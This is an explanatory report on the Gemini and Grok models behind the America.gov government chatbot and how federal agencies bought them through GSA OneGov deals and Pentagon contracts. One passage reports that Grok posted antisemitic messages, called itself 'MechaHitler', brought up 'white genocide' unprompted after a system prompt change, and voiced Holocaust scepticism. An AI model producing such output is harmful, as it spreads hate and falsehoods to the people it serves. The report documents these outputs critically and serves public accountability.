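# Google Gemini and xAI Grok as the models behind America.gov

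## What America.gov is and how federal agencies buy AI models

America.gov is a US government website where a chatbot answers questions about federal services, such as how to renew a passport or replace a Social Security card. President Donald Trump launched it on 29 September 2026. The chatbot's answers come from large language models, which are programs that write text in response to a written prompt. According to Joe Gebbia, the US chief design officer, the site uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Elon Musk's xAI is now part of SpaceX and also goes by the name SpaceXAI.

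*Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026), a guide published by the news site Axios on launch day, noted that America.gov does not prominently identify its models. Yet the answers appear under the government's name, and people may rely on them when they claim a benefit or try to meet a deadline. The public therefore has an interest in who supplies the models, on what terms, and how the government chose those suppliers.

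### What the site does now and what comes in 2027

The America.gov homepage is mostly a box for typing a question. The chatbot draws on about 29,000 government websites and links to the official pages behind each answer, according to *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026). When an agency updates its pages, America.gov can use the new text immediately, Gebbia said in remarks reported by the government technology trade outlet FedScoop in *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together* (2026).

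Users can type, or speak in English, Spanish or French. They can ask follow-up questions, rate a reply, and upload a PDF, such as an agency letter, to ask what it means. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) gives the example of Social Security retirement benefits. The chatbot explains at what age a person can start, whether they can apply online and what information to have ready, but it cannot file the claim.

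Users can ask questions without an account. A privacy notice above the chat box, quoted by FedScoop, tells them to share only what is necessary and that the site may use their approximate location. It also states that the "AI providers do not retain your prompts or responses." The site itself may keep a response for up to two hours, stored under a hash of the question (a string of characters computed from the text) rather than the question itself.

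The chatbot answers some requests only in part. When Axios tried one of the site's suggested questions, about investing in a child's future, the chatbot replied that it could not give investment, tax or legal advice, but it still listed some methods that families use. The site also offers no campaign or party information, according to its help pages.

For now, America.gov mostly directs people to other sites. The plan is to let them complete government business without leaving it. The site's page of coming features lists forms, applications and renewals "all in one place" by early 2027, Scribner reported. At the launch, Gebbia described a newlywed changing their name and submitting the documents through the platform, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio described people completing a passport application there from start to finish.

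Mary Bati, the chief information officer of the White House team that built the site, gave the most specific timetable five weeks later. In an interview reported in FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (2026), she said that online passport applications would begin to go live in December 2026 and that the "vast majority of Americans" would be able to use them by the end of 2027. Together with the site's own date of "early 2027", this suggests a staged release in which most services would only begin to arrive then. Technologists who had worked on public services told FedScoop that the site should be judged on whether it could deliver such transactions securely, and that the launch version could not yet do so.

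### The executive order behind the site

Trump signed an executive order, "Streamlining Access to Government Services Through America.gov", at the launch event. Bureaucracy Times, a blog that follows the Federal Register (the government's official journal), identifies it as Executive Order 14432 and goes through it section by section in *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026). A blog is a weak authority for a legal text, but this one's account agrees with the press reports wherever they overlap.

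The order directs three bodies to establish the site as "the single point of entry" (quoted in FedScoop) for covered services online: the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates many purchases for the rest of the government; the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues management instructions to agencies; and the National Design Studio, the White House design team that Gebbia leads.

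Covered services are online services with more than 100,000 users a year. The order excludes the Department of War, the intelligence agencies, and tax filing with the Internal Revenue Service. OMB has 90 days to tell the other agencies how to connect their services. That period ends on 28 December 2026 if counted from the order's signing.

People will sign in through Login.gov, the GSA's existing service for confirming who a user is. This part of the order builds on a 31 August memo, *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (Vought, 2026), in which Vought, as OMB director, instructed agencies to adopt Login.gov for public websites that require a sign-in. The memo justified this partly on cost, since agencies were repeatedly verifying the same people and often paying commercial vendors to check facts that the government might already hold. MeriTalk reported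 that agencies have two years to move most of their public-facing sites to Login.gov.

According to Bureaucracy Times, users can ask questions anonymously but will have to sign in for the transactions planned for later. This would explain how the mandatory sign-in fits with Gebbia's launch remarks, in which he stressed that users need not log in.

The order also bars the site from creating "a centralized Federal system of records" on Americans. In US privacy law, a system of records is a set of files from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or number, so the clause appears to leave each agency in charge of its own files. Bureaucracy Times objects that one shared login would still open all of those files, and that the order doesn't specify what logs the login service keeps. The blog labels this an inference, and it is a reasonable one, because a log of which services a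 person signed in to can be revealing even if nobody merges the underlying records.

Section 2(e) of the order reportedly requires any "super intelligence" used with the site to be accurate, reliable and transparent. This includes ordinary chatbots, because a companion order signed the same day directs the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" wherever it used to write "Artificial Intelligence", and keeps the old statutory definition. The site does not prominently name its models, which is somewhat at odds with the transparency requirement. But transparency might also mean showing the sources of each answer, and the site does that.

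### Who does what

Trump created the National Design Studio in August 2025 with an order, the White House's *Improving Our Nation Through Better Design* (2025), which said the government had "lagged behind in usability and aesthetics". Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb, became chief design officer, a post created by the same order. The studio's formal role was to coordinate and advise. FedScoop quoted the order as providing that it "will advise agencies" on design costs and standards, with first results due from the agencies by 4 July 2026. By September, however, the studio had built a national website itself. Trump named Edward Coristine, a member of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting group, as the lead engineer.

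The GSA operates the site and hosts its infrastructure. It also runs Login.gov, where the studio has a smaller role. When the two began redesigning Login.gov in July 2026, the GSA kept the authority to decide which changes to adopt, according to Konkel (2026) in *GSA taps White House design team to revamp Login.gov*.

Individual agencies keep their own functions. Bati told her interviewer that the White House, the studio and the GSA "don't own" them. For passports, the chatbot gives users access to a system that the State Department runs, and the department still decides who gets a passport. Bati's description does not make clear whether a language model will ever handle the details on an application or whether the chatbot will simply send the user to the agency's system. This will affect how much personal information reaches the model suppliers once people start filing forms.

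Google calls itself a "technology partner" in *Google is a technology partner for the launch of America.gov* (Kelly, 2026). The term has no meaning in procurement law and could describe either a company with a direct government contract or one whose product reaches the government through someone else's contract. FedScoop reported that on launch day it was unclear how the government had procured the AI, and the White House did not immediately answer the outlet's questions about agreements or contracts.

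### How a federal agency buys an AI model

A technology company can sell an agency access to a model in two ways. It can sell licences to a finished assistant, which employees use much as the public uses ChatGPT. It can also sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets the agency's own software send questions to the model and receive text back, usually at a price based on the volume of text. A public chatbot such as America.gov needs API access, so staff licences alone are not evidence of how an agency pays for a public website.

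Whatever form a purchase takes, the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 normally requires a federal agency to hold an open competition. The agency announces what it needs, lets any qualified company make an offer, and chooses by criteria it published beforehand. This can take many months for a large purchase.

Agencies buy most software more quickly, through the GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of long-term contracts with thousands of vendors. A company negotiates prices and terms with the GSA once, and any agency can then place orders against that contract. The law treats the schedule as competitive because it is open to all responsible vendors, and an agency typically compares a few of them without running a full public contest. If the agency wants a particular brand and the order is large, it normally has to justify the choice in writing.

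Many software makers do not hold a schedule contract themselves. They sell through a reseller, a company that specialises in government paperwork and holds the contract. Carahsoft, in Virginia, is one of the largest. Buying through a reseller can make a purchase much harder to trace, because the official record may list the reseller as the vendor and mention the maker only in the description of the goods, or not at all. A model can be even harder to trace when it is one component of a cloud contract, or when the firm that builds a website buys the access and bills the agency for the whole job.

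In 2025 the GSA added OneGov deals to this system. In a OneGov deal, the GSA negotiates with the maker, even if a reseller handles the orders, and sets one price and one set of terms for all federal agencies. The reasoning is that the government is one very large customer and should get a discount to match. An agency that wants the product still has to place its own order, so the announcement of a deal does not show whether a particular agency bought the product or what it used it for. FedScoop described the programme as providing AI services to agencies "at almost no cost". Both Google and xAI have OneGov deals.

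An agency can also give a contract to one company without inviting others to compete, which is called a sole-source award. The 1984 act allows this in seven circumstances, including when only one company can meet the need, when the need is unusually urgent, and when the head of the agency finds that the public interest requires it. In most of these circumstances, an official has to sign a written justification, which the agency generally has to publish within 14 days of the award. Where a justification exists, it is often the best evidence of why the government wanted a particular company.

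Before agencies use cloud services, which include most language models, the services also go through FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks their security. An independent assessor typically tests the service against a standard set of controls, which are stricter for services where a breach would do more harm. The agency then decides whether to authorise the service for its own system. FedRAMP covers data protection and system security. It does not test whether a model gives correct answers, for example about Medicare.

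Two public websites record much of this activity. Agencies post upcoming purchases, award notices and sole-source justifications on SAM.gov, and anyone can search contract awards by agency, vendor, date and amount on USAspending.gov. Each award is listed under the agency that made it, so a search for the America.gov models would have to cover at least the GSA, which operates the site, and the Executive Office of the President, which houses the National Design Studio.

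Spending records can also omit small purchases, because agencies generally need not report individual purchases below the micro-purchase threshold, which regulators set at $15,000 in October 2025. Agencies also need not seek competing offers for purchases that small. The rule is meant to spare officials paperwork on minor purchases such as printer paper, but an order that costs almost nothing under a OneGov deal can also fall below the threshold, however many people use the product. Finding no record on USAspending.gov is therefore weak evidence that no purchase took place.

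This is an outline of the rules as they stood when America.gov went online. Nearly eight weeks later, on 21 November, the White House issued a new order on the subject, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026).

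## July to September 2025: government-wide deals for Gemini and Grok

The GSA's OneGov programme began in April 2025 and turned to AI that summer. In July the White House published an AI Action Plan. It required agencies to provide a leading language model to any employee whose work could benefit from one, according to FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*. Between 6 August and 25 September the GSA announced offers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, in that order, each at a dollar or less per agency.

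### What each deal offered

On 21 August, the GSA (2025) announced Gemini for Government at $0.47 per agency. An earlier deal had taken 71% off Google Workspace, the company's email and document suite. The new package contained the Gemini models, a search tool for an organisation's own files, image and video generation, and NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents the user supplies. Employees also got ready-made agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with several steps) and could build their own. Google's cloud platform already had FedRAMP High authorisation, which requires the programme's strictest controls.

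Grok followed five weeks later, on 25 September, when the GSA (2025) announced that agencies could have Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, a version that costs less to run, for $0.42 over 18 months. This was the lowest price and the longest term of any OneGov AI deal so far. xAI promised training and a team of its engineers to help agencies build the models into their work. Agencies that wanted more features or higher usage limits had an "upgrade path" to subscriptions in line with FedRAMP and the Defense Department's security levels. This wording suggests that the 42-cent product did not yet meet those standards, so an agency with sensitive data could probably start more easily with Gemini.

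Both announcements describe tools for government staff. Neither mentions a chatbot for the public, although Google's package did include some cloud services.

OpenAI and Anthropic made their deals before Google and xAI. On 6 August, the GSA (2025) announced ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency for a year. On 12 August, Anthropic matched the price, and the GSA (2025) extended the Claude offer to Congress and the courts, if they approved it.

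| Company and product | Announced | Price per agency | Length, as announced | Due to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Enterprise | 6 August 2025 | $1 | One year | 30 September 2026 |
| Anthropic: Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | 12 August 2025 | $1 | Up to one year | 30 September 2026 |
| Google: Gemini for Government | 21 August 2025 | $0.47 | "Through 2026" | 30 September 2026 |
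| xAI: Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | 25 September 2025 | $0.42 | 18 months | March 2027 |

The OpenAI and Anthropic offers were announced in August 2025 for one year, but FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*, published in August 2026, gave 30 September 2026 as the end date for both. That is the last day of the government's financial year. *Transform Agency Operations with Google Gemini for Government through GSA OneGov*, a page by the reseller Carahsoft, gave the same end date for the Gemini offer. The GSA called the Gemini price "valid through 2026", probably meaning the 2026 financial year. For Grok, 18 months from the announcement is 25 March 2027, which agrees with the GSA's "until March 2027".

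America.gov went online one day before Gemini's original price was due to expire, and about six months before Grok's. The GSA has since moved Gemini's expiry date to February 2027, according to the 25 November 2026 update of its *Buy SI* price list.

### Why a company sells a model for 42 cents

These prices were far below the usual ones. The Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* quotes a GSA spokesperson who put the earlier schedule price of ChatGPT Enterprise at $191 per user a year. Under the new deal, an agency with 1,000 users paid $1 instead of $191,000.

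The companies presumably expect to earn the money back. On the day of the Anthropic deal, Constellation Research's *Anthropic matches OpenAI $1 deal for US government* (2025) described both $1 offers as a bet on profitable government contracts later. A sceptical column, Washington Technology's *GSA’s OneGov deals hype billions in savings* (2025), compared the offers to the deep discounts that suppliers used to give the columnist's family restaurant, losing money on one item and making it up on others. Similarly, an agency whose staff get used to Gemini may buy other Google products, and will probably have to pay more for Gemini once the offer ends.

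The companies may also gain influence. Shadid argues in *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* that AI companies are copying Palantir and SpaceX, which started with cheap pilot projects and moved on to long federal contracts. On this view, a company already supplying the government can help shape the security and compliance standards that later competitors must meet.

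Federal purchasing rules use the term "buying-in" for the risky part of this strategy, in which a company bids below its costs and hopes to raise the price afterwards or win follow-on contracts at inflated prices. The rules don't forbid low bids, but they require contracting officers to make sure the company doesn't recover its losses this way.

Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, applied that warning to OneGov in a paper and a talk that FedScoop covered. Tillipman's main concern is that staff will come to depend on a product out of habit. Employees who change assistants lose saved projects and familiar routines, and an agency that switches must also pay for new licences. The agency can bargain best before its staff depend on the product, and Tillipman expects that advantage to be gone by renewal. Carahsoft's terms for Gemini required customers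 to renew at a per-user price when the promotion ended.

The argument seems stronger for staff assistants than for a public website. Developers who use a model through an API can often switch to another company's model without users having to learn anything new, although they would need to test the answers again.

Other critics doubted that the deals were properly competitive. On 15 August Ask Sage, whose software gives government users access to AI models, filed protests against the OpenAI and Anthropic deals with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog that hears contract disputes. According to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025), Ask Sage claimed that the GSA had got around the competition rules and the requirement to base commercial prices on a catalogue or the market. It also claimed that the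 products lacked FedRAMP authorisation. Nicolas Chaillan, the company's chief executive, said that $1 bought only the user interface and that agencies would still pay regular fees for secure models.

Ask Sage had a commercial interest in the outcome, since a smaller firm cannot easily match a price of $1. Its security complaint also seems to conflict with the GSA's statement that Claude for Government could handle FedRAMP High work. The GAO had until 24 November to decide the protests, which did not cover Google or xAI.

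Ask Sage also objected that the GSA had signed the OpenAI and Anthropic contracts with Carahsoft, a reseller, even though it promotes OneGov as a way to deal directly with software makers. The complaint applied to many other OneGov deals. By September, Washington Technology had counted 13 companies with OneGov agreements, including Google, and found that only Amazon Web Services and Microsoft held their own schedule contracts. Its columnist had asked the GSA for the contract numbers to track spending, and had filed a freedom-of-information request for some of the agreements. The GSA had not responded to either request.

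The GSA argued that the government had bargaining power as a single customer and that the deals let agencies try AI products cheaply before committing to them. The worry about dependence came up in September 2025, when MeriTalk reported that officials were trying to lengthen the short deals so that agencies would not "see OEM creep within their infrastructure". OEM stands for original equipment manufacturer, which here means the software's maker. A longer deal protects an agency from a sudden price rise but also gives staff more time to become dependent, so it only partly answers Tillipman's concern.

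A year later the GSA estimated that OneGov had saved about $1.68 billion. Of this, $1.4 billion came from AI deals that reached roughly 3.5 million employees, or $400 per employee. The GSA probably calculated this by pricing the licences at their normal rates, including many that agencies would never have bought at those rates. When the $1 ChatGPT offer ended, OpenAI raised the price, charging the government by use at half its usual rate.

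### Grok's July posts and the Defense Department award

In June 2025 xAI seemed to be on the same path as its competitors. GSA employees met xAI representatives on 4 June, a source told FedScoop. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* also describes an xAI service agreement on Carahsoft's website, in a file containing the words "GSA Approved 6.26.25". The GSA had apparently accepted xAI's terms by the end of June.

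In early July, Grok posted a series of antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network, where the chatbot replies to users in public. Grok called itself "MechaHitler". It also claimed that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in far-left activism, according to MediaPost's *xAI Announces Grok Chatbot Products For US Government*. In May, Grok had already brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

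The July posts followed a change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a chatbot before any user's question. The change apparently added an instruction to "not shy away" from certain claims, according to FedScoop's *Advocacy groups urge OMB to bar Grok from federal government*. xAI apologised and blamed an update to a code path, and the instruction was removed from the prompt.

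An agency that uses Grok through an API normally writes its own system prompt, so an instruction meant for the chatbot on X would not automatically affect the agency's version. But a fairly small change had been enough to make Grok praise Hitler, and xAI had released that change, so an agency that relied on xAI to test its updates had some reason to worry.

On 14 July, days after the apology, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for national security work. The department could spend up to $200 million under each contract, though actual payments could be far lower.

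xAI announced its award the same day and introduced Grok for Government, a set of products for public agencies. It also said that agencies could now buy its products through the GSA's schedule, which would make them available to "every federal government department, agency, or office", as quoted in Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025).

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, challenged the award in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 10 September, which her office summarised in *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025). A former Pentagon contracting official had said that xAI's contract "came out of nowhere", whereas the department had spent months considering xAI's competitors. Warren asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he was working for the government, what xAI would do, and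 who would answer for any failures. She also warned that the department might find it hard to switch suppliers later. xAI's late entry does not prove favouritism, and its contract had the same ceiling as the other three companies', but asking about it was reasonable so soon after the July posts.

### Off the list in August, approved in September

On 14 August the GSA opened USAi, a website where government employees can try AI models before their agency buys any. They can chat with the models, use them to write code or summarise documents, and test them through an API. The GSA offered USAi to agencies for free. At launch it had models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, but none from xAI.

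Before the GSA adds a model to USAi, it runs three evaluations, an official told FedScoop. The first concerns safety and includes a check for hate speech. The second measures how well the model answers questions, and the third is red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Zach Whitman, the GSA's chief AI officer, had said earlier in August that the team still had to evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 together before it could take the results to a safety board, so Grok's absence from USAi did not necessarily mean that it had failed.

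The same day, WIRED reported that xAI had been in line for a deal like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but that the plan had fallen through after the July posts. According to FedScoop, two of WIRED's sources said they believed the posts were the reason. FedScoop had also found some signs of a retreat. Carahsoft had removed its federal xAI offering from its website and left only one for state and local governments. A GSA code repository that mentioned Grok had also disappeared from public view in July, after FedScoop asked the agency about it.

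The GSA did not directly address WIRED's account in its reply to FedScoop. A spokesperson said that the agency was "engaging all companies equally" and that a model's absence did not amount to "exclusion or a final determination".

About two weeks later, WIRED published internal GSA emails. In one, quoted in Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved*, Josh Gruenbaum wrote that Grok "needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH [White House]". Gruenbaum was commissioner of the Federal Acquisition Service, the part of the GSA that runs the schedule.

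The words "go back" support the earlier report that the GSA had taken xAI off the schedule. "Per the WH" shows that Gruenbaum understood the White House to want it restored, but the quoted line doesn't show who at the White House had asked, or why. Landymore, of the news site Futurism, described the email as an order to reverse the GSA's decision. That may well be right, but the Futurism and Engadget articles both rely on WIRED's documents, so they don't independently confirm it.

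The GSA gave its own explanation with the deal on 25 September. In FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*, an official said that the agency's AI safety team had examined Grok 3 and Grok 4 with help from GSA data scientists. The team tested for systematic bias, tried to reproduce the behaviour reported in July, and looked for its root cause. The office of the chief data officer then decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines.

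This account is compatible with the email, since the White House may have pushed for xAI's return and Grok 4 may also have passed the tests. But the evidence for it is limited. The official is unnamed, and FedScoop's report gives no scores or pass mark and does not mention any test of Grok 4 Fast, which was part of the deal. Grok was also still missing from USAi when the GSA announced its approval.

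Axios reported in *Trump admin to use Elon Musk's Grok chatbot for government business* that the administration had approved Grok for official use at every agency. Each agency still had to decide what to use the model for and whether it was secure enough.

### The federal rules that critics said Grok failed

By then, critics had been trying for months to keep Grok out of government. In April, dozens of House Democrats had written to OMB to ask how extensively the administration was using xAI's technology. After the July posts, a bipartisan group of senators pressed Musk for an explanation, according to *Sen. Ossoff, Colleagues Launch Inquiry into Department of Defense’s Use of AI*, from Senator Jon Ossoff's office.

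The most detailed objection came on 28 August in a letter to Russell Vought at OMB from more than 30 advocacy groups, led by the consumer group Public Citizen and the racial justice organisation Color of Change. The groups argued that Grok failed OMB's own rules (Public Citizen, 2025). An April 2025 memo, M-25-21, requires agencies to stop using an AI system if they cannot properly reduce its risks. A companion memo, M-25-22, applies the same standards to purchases. The groups asked OMB to ban Grok from all federal work and pointed out that nobody had published an evaluation of Grok under either memo. xAI did not respond when Axios (2025) asked it for comment.

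The letter also invoked Trump's July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which the groups misnumbered as 14099 instead of 14319. Under the order, agencies should buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking includes historical accuracy, and the groups cited times when Grok had expressed scepticism about the Holocaust's death toll.

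Such answers would probably fail the standard, but the order left the implementing guidance to OMB, which had not yet issued it when the GSA approved Grok. The rule in M-25-21 depends on whether an agency can reduce the risks. xAI could say that it had already reduced them, since the instruction behind the July posts was gone. The groups saw a recurring pattern that outsiders could not check. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen told FedScoop that xAI had released no safety report for its latest model, and called for audits by firms with no ties to AI companies.

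On 10 September, at the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2025) hearing, senators questioned Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, about the executive order. Senator Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, raised WIRED's report that the White House had pressed the GSA to approve Grok, and asked Kratsios to commit to keeping antisemitic AI out of federal agencies. Her office published the exchange in *During Rosen Questioning, Trump Administration Refuses to Directly Commit*. Kratsios did not address the report, but he promised to carry out the order and agreed that Rosen's examples "obviously aren't truth-seeking and accurate". Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, then showed him a post in which Grok described itself as trained to be a conservative alternative. Kratsios replied that a model would violate the order if it "wasn't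 truth seeking or accurate".

The coalition emphasized these answers in a second letter to Vought on 29 October, Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025), which treated them as an official admission that Grok's reported outputs broke the order. That is a fair reading of what Kratsios said about Rosen's examples, but he did not say the version on sale to agencies failed the standard. The groups asked OMB to suspend Grok until someone had checked it against the two memos, and to publish any safety tests the government had already run.

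## October 2025 to September 2026: both models spread through the government

About six weeks after Public Citizen's October letter, the largest federal department gave its whole workforce access to Gemini. Before the end of 2025, it had also agreed to add Grok. When America.gov went online in September 2026, Google and xAI were already established suppliers to the government.

### GenAI.mil

On 9 December 2025, the Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a site where military and civilian staff and contractors can use commercial AI models for their work. At first it offered only Gemini for Government, which could search documents and the web before answering, according to the department's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). (Trump has renamed it the Department of War by executive order, though only Congress can change the name in law.)

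Every tool on the site had clearance for Impact Level 5. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* explains that this is the highest level for sensitive but unclassified information on the Pentagon's scale for cloud security.

The launch confused some staff. A pop-up appeared on their computers with a link and the words "I want YOU to use AI", and at least one senior Army official wondered whether it was a cyberattack. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reports that a memo and videos from Hegseth cleared up the confusion. In the memo, Hegseth told everyone in the department to log in and use AI every day.

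The agreement with xAI followed soon afterwards. In *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, the Department of War said that it planned to have Grok on the site in early 2026, also at Impact Level 5, and that staff would get real-time information from X. Grok did not arrive until 31 August 2026, the same day as ChatGPT, and both had Level 5 clearance. The department gave no reason for the delay when it announced Grok's arrival, and it no longer listed the information from X among the features.

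By then GenAI.mil had more than 1.7 million users, out of over 3 million personnel. Gemini had been the only model on the site for almost nine months, so this is effectively a count of Gemini users. It appears to include everyone who had ever signed on, and because personnel were under orders to try the tool, it is a poor measure of regular use.

The Pentagon had planned to offer Claude as well. Anthropic wanted contract terms prohibiting the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a "supply-chain risk". A federal judge ruled in late August that the designation was unlawful.

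The dispute may also have affected America.gov. For seven months before the launch, agencies were under a presidential order to drop Anthropic, one of the four companies with the GSA's 2025 AI deals. This would have made Anthropic's model, Claude, an awkward choice for a White House website, although nobody has said that the studio considered using it.

It also helped Grok gain access to classified work. Claude had been the only model on the military's most sensitive systems until February, when xAI signed an agreement to provide Grok there, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). In May, Google and SpaceX were among seven companies that signed agreements for classified networks, according to DW.

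None of this gave the GSA a ready-made way to run a public chatbot. The Pentagon's agreements cover its own work, and Impact Level 5 and FedRAMP set requirements for protecting data, not for the accuracy of answers.

### From xAI to SpaceX to Starshield AI

The company that makes Grok changed hands between its 2025 contracts and the launch of America.gov. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, announced that it was acquiring xAI. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reported that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, citing people familiar with it. Musk said in May that xAI would stop being a separate company under SpaceX, and SpaceX went public in June. On 6 July xAI announced on X that its name was now SpaceXAI. Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* noted that the new name had reportedly not yet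 appeared in official filings.

The Pentagon used yet another name for the product in its August announcement, "Starshield AI's Grok for Government". Starshield is SpaceX's brand for government customers, and until then it mainly meant satellite services. DefenseScoop describes the product as an xAI Grok model adapted for federal use, so the new name doesn't mean SpaceX built a different model.

| Date | Agreement or launch | Supplier as named at the time |
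|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million | xAI |
| September 2025 | OneGov deal | xAI |
| December 2025 | Agreement to add Grok to GenAI.mil | xAI |
| February 2026 | Agreement on classified systems | xAI |
| May 2026 | Agreement on classified networks | SpaceX |
| August 2026 | Grok's launch on GenAI.mil | Starshield AI |

Even the press has trouble identifying the contractor. When Grok joined GenAI.mil, the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk's Grok for military use* (2026) reported that the department had signed a contract with Starshield AI more than a year earlier. The Pentagon had announced it as a contract with xAI, about six months before SpaceX bought xAI.

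Only a legal entity, not a brand, can sign a contract. It matters which entity signed, most simply because spending records list awards under that entity's name. A search for "xAI" on USAspending.gov could miss an order placed with SpaceX, and a search for "SpaceX" would also return many awards for rocket launches.

The company that signs a contract must also perform it and answer for any breach, and the government relies on that company's legal certifications. Federal law generally forbids a contractor to transfer its contract to another company. If the business behind a contract moves to a new owner, the government can accept that owner in the contractor's place through a novation agreement. A purchase of the contractor's shares doesn't require a novation agreement if the contractor itself survives.

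SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), dated 31 January, is between Space Exploration Technologies Corp., X.AI Holdings Corp., and K2 Merger Sub Inc., a SpaceX subsidiary. Buyers often create such a subsidiary to merge into the company they are buying, which then survives under its new owner. If the merger worked that way, xAI's federal contracts probably stayed with the same legal entity. Musk's later plan to end xAI's separate existence could have moved them to another, but the brand names do not show whether it did.

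The merger also changed the government's bargaining position. In 2025 SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the main national security launch programme, and all five American missions to the International Space Station, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). An agency can replace a chatbot fairly easily, but it may be more reluctant to antagonise the chatbot's maker when the government has few other ways of reaching orbit.

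### What happened when the cheap deals ran out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each handled the September expiry of their 2025 OneGov offers differently.

OpenAI agreed new terms on 10 September. They waive the licence fee, normally $15 per user a month, and halve the price of usage, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). The agreement runs from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028. It has no minimum order, and state, local and tribal governments can use it too. Agencies can buy from OpenAI directly, through resellers or through cloud marketplaces, as Will (2026) reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*.

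Free licences with half-price usage will almost certainly cost agencies more than the old deal, under which each agency paid $1 however many questions its staff asked. The bill now grows with every question. Jessica Tillipman had warned of such a rise. Before the new agreement, Birgit Smeltzer, who directs the GSA's office for IT products, also predicted that OneGov prices "will eventually increase", according to Government Executive's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI*. Still, the discount is large, and an agency that has made no spending commitment can leave.

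Anthropic extended its offer by a month, which left Gemini as the only deal still due to lapse at the end of September, Robles (2026) reported on 17 September in *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month*. Google extended its offer later that month and again in November, as Will (2026) reported in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. Google declined to comment on the second extension. Grok's offer did not need renewing yet.

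Both suppliers' promotional prices were in force on 29 September. For America.gov, Google's 47-cent price may matter less than the 20% discount the same deal gave agencies on the list price of Google's own cloud services. Google sells API access through its cloud, so if the site's builders bought Gemini under the OneGov deal, they may well have paid about 80% of the normal rate for each question.

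### How much the deals saved

The GSA's estimate of OneGov's savings was $800 million in March 2026. Soon afterwards, GSA's *OneGov Saves Taxpayers $1.1 Billion in First Year* raised the estimate by $300 million. By late summer, Smeltzer put the savings at $1.62 billion, close to the total the agency announced in September.

The GSA did not explain the calculation when it announced the September figure. Smeltzer attributed the AI share, about $1.4 billion, to limited-time discounts, which suggests that the GSA compared the promotional prices with normal ones. She also thought the total might be too low, because agencies could have used OneGov prices to negotiate their own contracts. Another GSA official told MeriTalk that about 90% "of the spend that was happening" had gone.

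That last description suits software that agencies had been buying for years, but it fits AI assistants poorly because few agencies had paid for them before the deals. The AI figure of $400 per employee also looks high even at normal prices, since a year of OpenAI's standard licence costs $180. The GSA may have counted the same employee under several products, or also assigned a value to usage.

### What the government spends on AI

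*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, an independent study for the Brookings Institution by Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), counted 1,743 new federal contracts between September 2023 and March 2026 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, compared with $675 million in the previous batch. The contracts' potential value, if agencies used them in full, was $91.8 billion.

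The newer batch covers about 30 months and the older one about 20, which accounts for part of the growth but not for a tenfold increase.

The Defense Department accounted for $90.7 billion of the potential value, or 98.9%. All the other agencies together had about $1.1 billion, which is less than the GSA says its AI deals saved. The comparison is rough, because some of those savings belong to the Pentagon and a search for two phrases will miss many purchases, but it makes it harder to believe that the GSA was measuring cuts in real AI budgets.

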